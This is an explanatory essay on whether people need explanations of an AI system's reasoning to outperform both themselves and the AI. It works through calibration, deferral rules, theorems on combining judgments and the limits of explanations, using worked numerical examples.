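# Is Interpretability Necessary for Human-AI Complementarity?

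## What complementarity, interpretability and confidence mean

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person working with an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes fewer errors than either would alone. Most research on it concerns AI-assisted decision making, in which an AI system recommends an answer and a person, who remains responsible, makes the final decision. For example, a judge may weigh bail with the help of a recidivism estimate, or a doctor may consult a model that predicts hospital readmission. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) argue that a rational developer would deploy such a team only if it adds something to the decision. Otherwise, if accuracy is all that matters, it makes sense to leave the decision to whichever of the two is better.

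Researchers disagree about what a person needs to see to tell a good AI recommendation from a bad one. Some have long held that the person must understand why the AI gave its answer. Others hold that it is enough to see the probability that the answer is correct, without any reasons. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what the words mean.

### Better than both

The formal condition is a single inequality. Let L be the average loss over a set of cases, where loss is any measure of error: the share of wrong answers in a diagnosis task, say, or the average distance from the true price in a valuation task. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, count a team as complementary when

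L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls the same thing synergy and requires the team to beat both the AI alone and the human alone. Many studies check only whether the team beats the human. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this weaker result human augmentation, which a team can achieve even when the AI would do better alone.

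Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the gap with two tasks from one earlier experiment, which used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for both. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. On classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which is complementarity. The hotel pattern seems to be the usual one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found that teams on average beat unaided people but fell short of the better of the person and the AI working alone.

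Complementarity is a relative standard. As Ferrario and colleagues point out, an unskilled person and an inaccurate model can meet it by performing less badly together than either does alone. It also leaves out fairness and the time the person spends, and nobody can compute it until the true answers are known.

### A thousand cases

Suppose a person and an AI separately answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with these results.

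| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Human wrong | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The person answers 800 of the 1,000 cases correctly and the AI 850. If the team keeps every answer on which both agree, it gets the 700 cases both got right and misses the 50 both got wrong, so its score depends on how it settles the 250 disagreements. To beat the AI, the team must settle more than 150 of them correctly, or more than 60%. To beat the person, it needs more than 100, or 40%. Tossing a coin over each disagreement would yield about 825 right answers, so a procedure that involves no judgment can produce human augmentation.

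In general, if only the AI is right in *a* cases and only the human in *h*, the team must settle more than a/(a + h) of the disagreements correctly. In the example, siding with the AI every time settles 60% of them correctly. Each time the person overrides the AI, they either add a right answer or lose one, so overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are correct. An override picked at random from the disagreements is correct 40% of the time (100 in 250). Whatever the person uses to decide when to override, whether an explanation, a number or their own sense of certainty, has to raise that rate above 50%.

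Two kinds of mistake lower the team's accuracy. Overreliance is accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Error recovery is the share of wrong AI answers that the person replaces with the right one. Someone who kept their own answer in all 100 cases where they alone were right would recover two-thirds of the AI's 150 errors. If they also accepted the AI's answer in the 150 cases where only the AI was right, the team would reach 95% accuracy.

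Real data can look much like this. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human judgments on 3,957 items from tasks related to the oversight of AI, such as detecting deception or unsafe actions. Committees of three people scored 62.5% and Anthropic's model Sonnet scored 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of items and only the model on 15.5%, so a perfect chooser between the two answers would have scored 78.0%. To beat the model, a team would have to choose correctly on more than about 55% of the items where exactly one side was right. That threshold rises quickly as the AI's lead over people grows. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled a set of tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and people scored 49.9%. Only the people were right on 8.9% of items,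 so when exactly one side was right, a team would have to choose correctly about three times in four just to match the model.

### Why people and AI fail on different cases

A human-AI team can gain from choosing between the person's answer and the model's only if the two make different errors. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) traces these differences to information and capability. People and models may have different information, as when a radiologist has talked to the patient but the model has only the scan. They also process the same information differently, because people draw on a general understanding of the world while models draw on patterns in very large sets of examples.

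Hemmer and colleagues tested each source in an experiment. In one, 101 participants estimated the prices of 15 houses, first alone and then with advice from a model that was given the address, the number of rooms and the floor area. About half of the participants also saw a photograph of each house, which the model never received. The model's average error was $163,080. Teams without the photograph had an average error of $160,095, which was not significantly better than the model alone, while teams with it had an average error of $148,009, which was. In the other experiment, 144 participants labelled distorted pictures with the help of one of two models. Both models were wrong on 4 of the 15 pictures, but the researchers had trained one of them, the complementary model, to do well where people tend to fail, so that its errors overlapped less with theirs. People alone mislabelled about 30%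 of the pictures. Their error fell to 24.7% with the ordinary model and to 14.6% with the complementary one.

Hemmer and colleagues also divide a team's potential gain into two parts. In the thousand-case example, a person could fix 100 of the AI's 150 errors by keeping their own answer. The other 50 need an answer that neither the person nor the AI had at the start. With only two options, that means rejecting an answer they both gave; with more options, it may mean finding a new one. Their example is a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour while the AI reports no cancer. After learning which regions of the scan drove the AI's output, the radiologist might correctly diagnose a benign tumour. Explanations could obviously help here, since no rule for choosing between two wrong answers can produce the right one. How much they help is less clear. In both experiments, this part of the gain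 was negative on average, because the losses from people changing the AI's right answers outweighed the gains from new right answers.

### Three forms of interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how or why an AI reached its output. Lipton (2016) warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the word covers several distinct ideas, and it still does. Kadem and Zheng (2026) distinguish three meanings in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

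Some models are simple enough for a person to follow the calculation from start to finish. A decision tree is a sequence of explicit rules, and a linear model adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a visible weight. But Lipton notes that a deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Other methods leave a complex model as it is and explain a single output afterwards. An explanation here is anything shown to a person as a reason for that output, such as highlighted words in a review, a heatmap over a scan or a written rationale. The widely used method SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Such an explanation can be plausible, meaning that it makes sense to the reader, without being faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model computed. Kadem and Zheng recount how researchers once thought that attention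 weights, which govern how much a language model draws on each word, showed the reasons for its outputs. In later experiments, researchers altered those weights drastically and the predictions did not change.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internals. Researchers switch off or alter a component and measure how the output changes. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe its goal as causal explanation of the network itself and treat the application, such as a medical diagnosis, as secondary. Classifications vary, and the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies mechanistic tools as after-the-fact methods.

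Experiments on human-AI teams mostly test explanations of single outputs, which are easy to show next to a recommendation. A person can use such an explanation to try to learn how the AI arrived at its answer, or to verify that the answer is correct. If an AI answers a question about a contract and highlights the relevant clause, the reader can check the answer against the clause, even if the model computed its answer in some other way. Faithfulness is essential for learning how the model works but may matter little for verification.

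### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish believing an output because of the content of its explanation from believing it for outside reasons, such as the model's track record. A confidence score, the AI's stated probability that its answer is correct, is an outside reason. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match the actual frequency of correct answers. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other.

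If the AI from the thousand cases, which is right 850 times, reports 85% confidence every time, its score is perfectly calibrated but useless for spotting errors, because it is the same for the 150 wrong answers as for the 850 right ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant score of 0.6. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem with estimates of quantities, where a model that always predicts the average with an enormous margin of error will always cover the true value but be uninformative.

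Suppose instead that the same AI's confidence score is 95% on 600 cases, of which it gets 570 right, and 70% on the other 400, of which it gets 280 right. This score is also perfectly calibrated, but 120 of the 150 errors are among the 400 low-confidence cases, so the person knows which cases to check. If the score were 60% and 20% on the same two groups, it would be badly calibrated but would discriminate between right and wrong answers exactly as well.

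The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains it as the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counting half. Random scores get 0.5 on average, and perfect discrimination gets 1. The constant score gets 0.5 and the two-level score about 0.74, which is realistic. Yona and colleagues found that published values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, and Shi and colleagues measured 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for that of Google's Gemini. Recalibration offers little help, since rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't change AUROC.

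A confidence score like this can be useful without anyone reading an explanation. Under deferral, a rule sends each case to either the AI or a person, usually based on the AI's confidence. If the rule hands over the 400 low-confidence cases, the team gains when the person gets more than 280 of them right. The person would get about 311 right, and the team would reach 88% accuracy, if the person's accuracy didn't depend on the AI's score, both among cases the AI gets right and among cases it gets wrong. But if the questions that are hard for the AI are also hard for the person, the person could get fewer than 280 right, and handing over the cases would lower the team's accuracy. A prediction set, which is a short list of answers built to contain the right one with a chosen probability, can also be used without an explanation.

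### What "necessary" could mean

The assumption that people need explanations grew out of arguments about trust. Lipton cites papers from 2015 and 2016 that treat interpretability as a prerequisite for trust, and replies that if trust means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model can be trusted without interpretation. But Lipton adds that people may also care which cases a model gets right, not only how many. Explanations seemed a natural way to identify those cases, because a person could doubt a prediction when the stated reason made no sense. Early user studies appeared to support this. In one, people judging whether reviews were deceptive were 51.1% accurate alone and 74.6% accurate with an AI that gave explanations. However, the AI alone was 87.0% accurate, and in all eight studies that Bansal and colleagues tabulate, the AI alone outperformed the human-AI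 team. From about 2019, experimenters began to test the assumption itself, and Bansal and colleagues were among those who compared explanations with a confidence score alone.

What such tests can show depends on how strictly "necessary" is read. On the strictest reading, no team can beat both of its members without interpretability. One clear counterexample would refute that, and the house-price teams look like one, since the model's advice was only a price and a range of uncertainty. The range shows how far off the price may be but not how the model reached it, so it doesn't count as interpretability.

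A more modest claim is that real people, who have limited attention and often misjudge their own ability, do not reach complementarity unless they can see the AI's reasons. Testing this requires experiments rather than arithmetic. The experiments must give some participants explanations and others only a recommendation or a number, and must also record the accuracy of the AI alone. A study in which explanations fail to help shows only that they are not sufficient, because showing that they are not necessary requires a team that achieves complementarity without them.

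The claim may also apply only to certain kinds of task. Perhaps people need the AI's reasons when it handles cases unlike those used to measure its confidence, or when they can check an argument but could not have produced the answer themselves. This could be true even if people do well with only a confidence score when estimating house prices or identifying birds, so evidence from such tasks does little to refute it.

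## What theory says about combining judgments by confidence alone

In the thousand-case example, the AI is right in 150 of the 250 disagreements and the person in 100. Suppose now that the AI reports its confidence along with each answer, and that the disagreements divide like this:

| | AI right | Person right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confident | 110 | 20 | 130 |
| AI unsure | 40 | 80 | 120 |

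A person who follows the AI only when it is confident gets 110 + 80 = 190 of the disagreements right. Adding the 700 cases that both got right, the team scores 89%, against 85% for the AI and 80% for the person, with no explanations from either. If the AI were instead right in 60% of the disagreements whether or not it was confident, the best policy would be to follow it every time, for a score of 85%.

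A confidence score therefore helps when, at some confidence level, the AI is wrong in more than half of its disagreements with the person. That level can be well above 50%. The table fits the calibrated score described earlier, which was 95% on 600 cases and 70% on 400. Suppose the 400 low-confidence cases consist of the 120 disagreements above and 280 agreements, 240 of them right. The AI is then right in 280 of the 400 cases, matching the 70% it reports, but in only a third of the 120 disagreements. A person who accepts every answer because 70% is better than even will end up with the AI's overall accuracy of 85%.

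A better rule is to compare the AI's confidence with one's own chance of being right. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) derives a switch point, the level of confidence at which the AI is as likely to be right as the person. The person should take the AI's answer when its confidence is above that point and keep their own when it is below. In the example, the person is right in 80% of cases in both groups (480 of 600 and 320 of 400), so they should follow the AI when its confidence is 95% but not when it is 70%. The derivation assumes that the person knows their own accuracy and that this accuracy does not vary with the AI's confidence.

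Under those assumptions the team's accuracy depends on three quantities: the person's accuracy *c*, the AI's accuracy *θ*, and the distance *d* between the AI's typical confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, it equals

c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)], where r = (logit c − logit θ)/d − d/2.

If a person is 80% accurate and an AI is 85% accurate with an AUROC of 0.74, the formula gives a team accuracy of 87.9%. With an AI that is only 80% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.90, team accuracy rises to 90.2%. A less accurate AI can therefore be the better partner if its confidence more reliably separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. This does not hold when the person is only guessing, because the best policy is then always to follow the AI.

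### When overriding pays

The same arithmetic applies to any way of settling disagreements. Campagner and colleagues describe each decision by its reliance pattern, three digits that show whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). In pattern 101, the person was right and kept their answer when the AI was wrong. In pattern 010, the person was wrong and rejected the AI's correct answer. Human Correction holds when 101 is more common than 010. Algorithmic Correction holds when switches to the AI's answer fix an error (011) more often than they introduce one (100).

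Their Theorem 1 states that a team that always keeps an answer the human and AI share is complementary if and only if both conditions hold. In the thousand-case example, following the AI only when it is confident easily meets both conditions, with 80 good overrides against 40 bad ones and 110 good switches against 20 bad ones.

Real people do sometimes abandon an answer they share with the AI. Theorem 4 allows for this. With P(101) for the share of cases that show pattern 101, and so on, a team is complementary exactly when

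P(101) − P(010) > P(110) − P(001), and

P(011) − P(100) > P(110) − P(001).

The right-hand side is the net harm from abandoning shared answers. Subtracting the AI's accuracy from the team's gives the first line, and subtracting the person's gives the second. The theorem follows from this arithmetic, so it holds for every team, with or without explanations.

Campagner and colleagues applied it to seven clinical datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's output and then made a final decision. Two of them came out like this:

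| Clinician's first answer | AI | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | 827 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 | 540 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Right | Right | 947 | 6,464 |

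On the knee scans, the radiologists scored 76% alone, the simulated AI 80% and the team 77%. The radiologists overrode the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, so Human Correction failed. On the colorectal videos, the endoscopists scored 77% alone, a real AI tool 73% and the team 80%. Correct overrides outnumbered wrong ones 954 to 251, and correct switches outnumbered wrong ones 827 to 540. The endoscopists even gained slightly from abandoning answers they shared with the AI.

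Three of the seven datasets showed complementarity. The other two were a small set of spinal X-rays and a set of endoscopies for ulcerative colitis. The clinicians were more accurate than the AI in all three. The AI was more accurate in the other four, and Human Correction failed every time. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it.

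Their own counts better fit a different account, in which the clinicians deferred too little to the AI and had no sign of which disagreements it would get right. In each of the four failures, the clinicians kept most of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, but also rejected most of the AI's right answers that contradicted theirs. On the knee scans, they kept 202 of 223 such right answers of their own and accepted only 46 of the AI's 284.

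### Why calibrated numbers are not enough

Giving both parties calibrated probabilities and fixing a rule for combining them, such as averaging the two or siding with whoever is more confident, does not safely supply that sign. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate member of the team, whatever the cases are like. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity, but they prove that any rule meeting it must follow the same member on essentially every case, unless another member is completely certain.

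A small case shows how this can happen. Take 12 yes-or-no questions of three kinds.

| Kind | Questions | True answer | Person's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Yes | 60% | 30% |
| B | 2 | No | 60% | 0% |
| C | 7 | No | 0% | 30% |

Suppose a person and an AI answer 12 yes-or-no questions. The answer is yes to the three A questions and no to the two B and seven C questions. The person cannot tell A from B and gives yes a 60% chance on those five questions. The AI cannot tell A from C and gives yes a 30% chance on those ten. Each gives yes a 0% chance on the remaining questions, so both are perfectly calibrated. On the A questions, the AI is 70% sure of no and the person is only 60% sure of yes, so a rule that sides with the more confident party gets all three wrong. The rule gets 9 of the 12 right, the same as the AI, while the person alone gets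 10. If 12 more questions are added with the roles reversed, the person and the AI each get 19 of the 24 right alone, and the rule gets 18.

The general proof works the same way. If a rule departs from some member's answer at some combination of probabilities, Peng and colleagues construct a set of cases in which the departure is a mistake, so that the rule does worse than that member and no better than the others. If the rule departs from every member at one combination or another, they mix these sets into one on which it does worse than every member. Complete certainty is an exception because a calibrated 0% or 100% is never wrong, whereas a calibrated 95% can still be far off in the cases where the other party disagrees. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an arrangement in which one party decides and the other intervenes only when certain.

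The theorem is a worst-case result that covers only yes-or-no outcomes, with each answer scored as right or wrong. If the measure is squared error instead, the average of the two probabilities never has a larger error than the worse member's probability. Whether the theorem extends to questions with three or more possible answers is an open question.

Most importantly, the theorem covers only deterministic rules that are fixed without any data on how the members' errors coincide. In the 24 questions, one party at 60% and the other at 30% always means yes, so anyone who had seen a few such questions answered could get all 24 right. The theorem also doesn't cover the policy that scored 89% in the thousand-case example, because the policy's cut-off came from a table that showed who was right at each level of confidence. Either an explanation or a track record might supply such information.

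### Confidence that fits the person's own

Even a rational person who builds up that record through experience may be unable to make the best decisions from calibrated confidence, according to *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023). The paper's only requirement for rationality is that someone who would say yes at given levels of their own confidence and the AI's would also say yes if either level were higher. Its Theorem 3 states that in some situations every policy that meets this requirement is worse than the best possible one, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative.

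For a concrete case, imagine 500 patients who may or may not benefit from a treatment.

| Doctor's own view | AI's stated chance of benefit | Patients | Patients who benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 20% | 300 | 60 |
| Doubtful | 60% | 100 | 80 |
| Hopeful | 60% | 100 | 40 |

The AI is calibrated, since 60 of the 300 patients it scores at 20% benefit, as do 120 of the 200 it scores at 60%. The doctor's view also carries some information, since 40% of the hopeful cases benefit, compared with 35% of the doubtful ones. The AI's 60% is an average over two groups that the doctor can tell apart and the AI cannot. The best policy is to treat only the middle group, which is right for 380 patients, or 76%. But a consistent doctor cannot treat a patient when doubtful and refuse one with the same AI score when hopeful. The best such a doctor can do is treat everyone at 60%, which is what the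 AI would do alone and is right for 72% of patients.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score human-aligned if this kind of reversal never occurs. Let *h* be the person's confidence that the answer is yes and *b* the AI's. Perfect alignment means that

P(yes | h, b) ≤ P(yes | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

If the score is perfectly aligned, some consistent policy is optimal. If the score is slightly misaligned, the best consistent policy falls short of the optimal policy by at most an amount proportional to the misalignment.

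Multicalibration ensures alignment by requiring a score to be calibrated within each of several groups as well as overall. Here the groups are the person's levels of confidence. The person states their confidence before seeing the AI's. The developers sort past cases into bins by the AI's score, separately for each level, and replace each score with the share of cases in its bin where the answer was yes. In the example, a doubtful doctor would now see 20% or 80% and a hopeful one would see 40%, and treating every patient whose score is above 50% would yield the full 76%.

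With this fix, the person gives an honest first opinion but no longer has to judge when to trust the AI. Once the AI's score is calibrated within every level of the person's confidence, it already contains any information that confidence could add. The best policy is then a fixed cut-off on that score, which a machine could apply. In existing data on four tasks, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that people with AI advice outperformed the AI only where its score was best aligned, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

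Alignment also makes a good policy easier to learn. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, measure the difficulty by regret, the total benefit a learner forgoes over *T* decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. With *H* levels of human confidence and *B* levels of AI confidence, each pair of levels may need its own rule if there is no alignment. In the worst case, any learner's regret then grows at least in proportion to √(HBT). Under perfect alignment, the best policy needs only one cut-off on the AI's score for each human level, so four human levels and ten AI levels require 4 cut-offs instead of 40 separate rules. A learner can then keep regret from growing faster than √(HT log T), regardless of the number of AI levels.

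The result assumes that the learner always finds out the truth afterwards, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the customer would have repaid it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also ran their tests with algorithms as the learners, using records from two studies of people who received AI advice. Algorithms that relied on alignment learned faster than one that did not, even though the scores in the records were only roughly aligned. The exception was a task of guessing incomes from census data, where the violations of alignment were severe.

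### Rules learned from past answers

Most positive results in this literature come from methods that use the data on joint errors that Peng and colleagues rule out. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) combine human and AI judgments with a statistical model. They asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks gave a probability for each category. The model assumes that the person and the network each have a hidden score for every category, that these scores are higher on average for the correct category, and that the person's scores are correlated with the network's. It estimates this correlation from images with known labels. For a new image, it uses Bayes' rule to find the category that best accounts for the person's answer and confidence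 and the network's probabilities.

On the most distorted images, combining the answers without any confidence information gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the people's confidence raised this to 68.6%, adding the networks' confidence instead raised it to 70.7%, and adding both raised it to 72.2%. When the model could also learn which categories the people and the networks each tended to get wrong, accuracy reached 74.8%.

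Steyvers and colleagues count a person and a network as complementary only if the pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which is a different test from beating each member alone. The mixed pairs had an advantage because their errors overlapped less. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network and about 0.7 between two people or two networks. But the mixed pair beat both other pairs only when the person and the network were similarly accurate. A lower correlation allows a larger gap in accuracy, but their calculations show that the gap can't exceed a certain size even when the correlation is zero.

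The method assumes normally distributed scores, one set of parameters for all people, and a supply of labelled cases similar to the new ones. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts it to language models and again learns the correlation from data. People in such a system don't need to understand the AI, but they also don't have to decide when to believe it. The result is therefore relevant to whether complementarity is possible without interpretability, but much less relevant to whether people can achieve it by looking at a confidence score.

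Learned deferral uses similar data to decide who should handle each case. Developers train a rule on past cases for which they have the person's answer, the AI's answer and the truth. The rule then sends each new case to whichever party is predicted to do better. Peng and colleagues cite a result that complementarity is achievable exactly when each party is stronger in some region of cases. In the thousand-case example, those regions are the two confidence groups. The AI is ahead by 570 to 480 in the first, and the person by 320 to 280 in the second. Peng and colleagues' theorem implies that calibrated probabilities alone are not generally enough to locate these regions, which is why developers need joint data.

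Deferral can also reach at most 95% accuracy in the example, because it cannot recover the 50 cases that both parties got wrong. The rule also depends on people continuing to make the same kinds of mistakes as in the training data, and it takes experiments to find out how well a language model's own confidence can guide it. With prediction sets, the person chooses from the AI's shortlist, so neither decides the case alone. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) defines complementarity for sets, but says it is still unclear how to guarantee that a team's average accuracy will exceed that of both members.

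### Exchanging predictions instead of reasons

Bayesian combination and deferral use at most one report from each party. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) lets the parties exchange probabilities over multiple rounds. The AI states a probability, the doctor replies with their own, and the AI revises. They continue until their probabilities are within a chosen distance ε of each other, without describing any evidence. The idea goes back to Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two perfectly rational people with the same prior beliefs cannot knowingly disagree.

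Collina, Goel and colleagues replace perfect rationality with a weaker condition, conversation calibration. Each party's probabilities must be right on average given its current probability and the other's latest one. When a party that meets this condition moves away from the other's probability, the move reduces squared error on average. Because the error can fall only so far, large disagreements cannot last. On all but a fraction δ of cases, the parties agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds, and their final predictions have a lower squared error than either party's first ones.

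The guarantee is weak in practice. The worst-case bound allows 1,000 rounds before the doctor and model agree to within ten percentage points on 90% of cases, and even a small fraction of that would be too many for any doctor. An efficient procedure can make any predictive model conversation-calibrated, but no such procedure exists for the doctor.

The parties can also agree without pooling what they know. Suppose two coins are tossed, each party sees a different one, and the question is whether the coins differ. Each says 50%, so they agree at once and stop there, although together they have seen enough to answer the question.

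Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, give a condition that excludes such cases. Whenever some formula that uses both parties' information beats a constant guess, at least one party must be able to beat a constant guess, if only slightly, from its own information. Under this condition, repeated exchange leads in the long run to predictions with a squared error about as low as that of the best joint formula in a given class, such as all weighted sums of the two parties' information. The exchange must be repeated because, in some cases, no way of combining the two best separate predictions would do as well. The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out this result because it allows each party only one fixed prediction. Collina, Gupta and colleagues write that their approach "circumvents the need for explanations".

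An experiment with AI agents in place of people shows how much the numbers have to carry. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, analyse a puzzle in which Alice sees the first and third of three coins and Bob sees the second. With heads as +1 and tails as −1, the chance that the answer is yes is

0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose the coins are heads, tails and heads. Alice opens with 70%, which lets Bob infer the first coin. Bob replies with 55%, which lets Alice infer the second. She arrives at 45%, so the best answer is no. If they may exchange only yes or no, Alice says yes, Bob says yes, and Alice learns nothing and says yes again. Under this rule, they choose wrongly in a quarter of all cases. But the advantage of probabilities depends on their being unbiased. When language models with partial views of a maze had to solve it together,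 their stated probabilities were often no more useful to their partners than proposals for the next move alone. Correcting the probabilities for bias consistently improved the results.

Alice can infer from Bob's 55% how the coin she cannot see landed, but only because she knows the formula behind that number. A doctor who reads 55% on a screen has no such formula and cannot tell which findings produced it. In the two-coin case, both parties would say 50% whatever they saw, so one of them has to tell the other how their coin landed.

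## What theory says an explanation must add

People might make better decisions if they saw the reasons for a model's prediction as well as the prediction itself. Most explanation methods compute those reasons from the model alone and never compare them with the correct answer. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proves that such an explanation cannot help people spot the model's mistakes unless they already know something about the task.

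### Why the model's reasons do not reveal its errors

Chen and colleagues separate three things a person might understand. The task decision boundary is the true rule that links each case x to its correct answer, f(x). The model decision boundary is the rule the model follows to give its answer, g(x). Model error, z(x), is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match.

Someone deciding whether to accept an AI's answer needs to know about z. Many experiments instead ask participants to predict a model's output, which measures their understanding of g. A person can become very good at these predictions without catching any of the model's mistakes.

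The proof begins with how software produces an explanation. SHAP, for example, measures how the model's output changes as its inputs vary, so it uses only g and x. Once the model and the case are fixed, the explanation is fixed too, whatever the correct answer is. A person can learn a lot about g from it. But to conclude that g is wrong, they must compare g with f, and the explanation contains no information about f beyond what the model learned in training. Chen and colleagues assume that the model's answer is already the best that this information allows, so improving on it requires further information from the person.

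One illustration is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort news articles by topic. An explanation highlights "basketball" in an article that the model labels as sport. The alien learns that the model links this string of characters with that label, but cannot tell whether it should. The alien does best to accept every answer, so the team can never do better than the AI alone. Someone who already knows the right answer can spot the AI's errors without an explanation. Explanations can therefore help catch errors only when people know something about the task but don't already know the answer.

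The same proof applies to a raw confidence score, which the model also computes from its own workings and the case. Calibrating the score adds information about f, because developers do it by comparing the score with correct answers. The alien could learn from a calibrated score that 40% of a certain group of answers are wrong, but would still have no better answer to give.

### How knowledge of the task exposes a mistake

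According to Chen and colleagues, people can use what they know to judge an explanation's relevance (whether the model used information that bears on the question) and its mechanism (whether the model used that information in the right direction). In one of their examples, a model treats a defendant's education as a reason to predict reoffending, although people know that education goes with less reoffending.

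Suppose such a model predicts that 100 defendants will reoffend, each with 70% confidence, and 70 of them do. For 20 of the 100, the explanation shows that a university degree raised the predicted risk, and only 6 of these 20 reoffend. Of the other 80, 64 reoffend. A judge who sees only the score has no reason to treat any of the 100 differently and gets 70 right by accepting every prediction. A judge who also sees the explanations, and knows that a degree should lower the risk, rejects the 20 predictions and gets 64 + 14 = 78 right. The alien would see the same explanations but, without the judge's knowledge about degrees, would have no reason to reject those 20.

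However, developers with enough past cases could find the same pattern and lower the score for those 20 defendants to 30%. Chen and colleagues themselves recommend a similar step, telling users how accurate a model has been when it relied on a particular feature, such as the word "Chicago" in a hotel review. An explanation therefore has a lasting advantage over a score only when the person knows something that the developers' data do not show.

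People might also learn about the task from an explanation. In one dataset of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a sign that a review was fake, because paid writers had invented reviews of Chicago hotels and tended to leave out details such as street names. Few people would guess this, but someone who worked out the reason could use it to judge later reviews.

Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on age and education. Each participant saw an AI prediction and the factor that supposedly drove it. When the researchers relabelled the factors "A" and "B", so that participants could not use what they knew, agreement with the AI rose from 54% to 71%. Participants who believed that education matters more than age agreed with the same predictions 91% of the time when the explanation pointed to education and 84% when it pointed to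 age. Task knowledge therefore affects how people respond to explanations. But the researchers invented the predictions and measured agreement, so the experiment cannot show that anyone became more accurate.

### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2022) argues that explanations produce complementarity only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld doubt that people can often catch errors by judging the AI's reasons, because a model may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one. Even a person who correctly rejects an answer because of its reason still has to solve the problem from scratch.

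Their main example is a maze. If the AI reports only that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, the person must trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, a quoted passage from a trusted source lets the person check the answer to a factual question. By contrast, a feature-importance chart for a defendant might show that prior arrests raised the predicted risk and age lowered it. The chart describes how the model reached its score, but the judge cannot use it to determine whether the defendant will reoffend.

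Whether an explanation lets someone verify an answer depends on the task as well as the explanation's format. Highlighted text can confirm a date in an encyclopedia article, but the highlighted words in a mixed product review may be the ones that misled the model. A drawn path that crosses a wall does not prove that a maze has no solution. A path to one exit does not show which of three exits is nearest, though Fok and Weld expect that the shortest paths to all three would.

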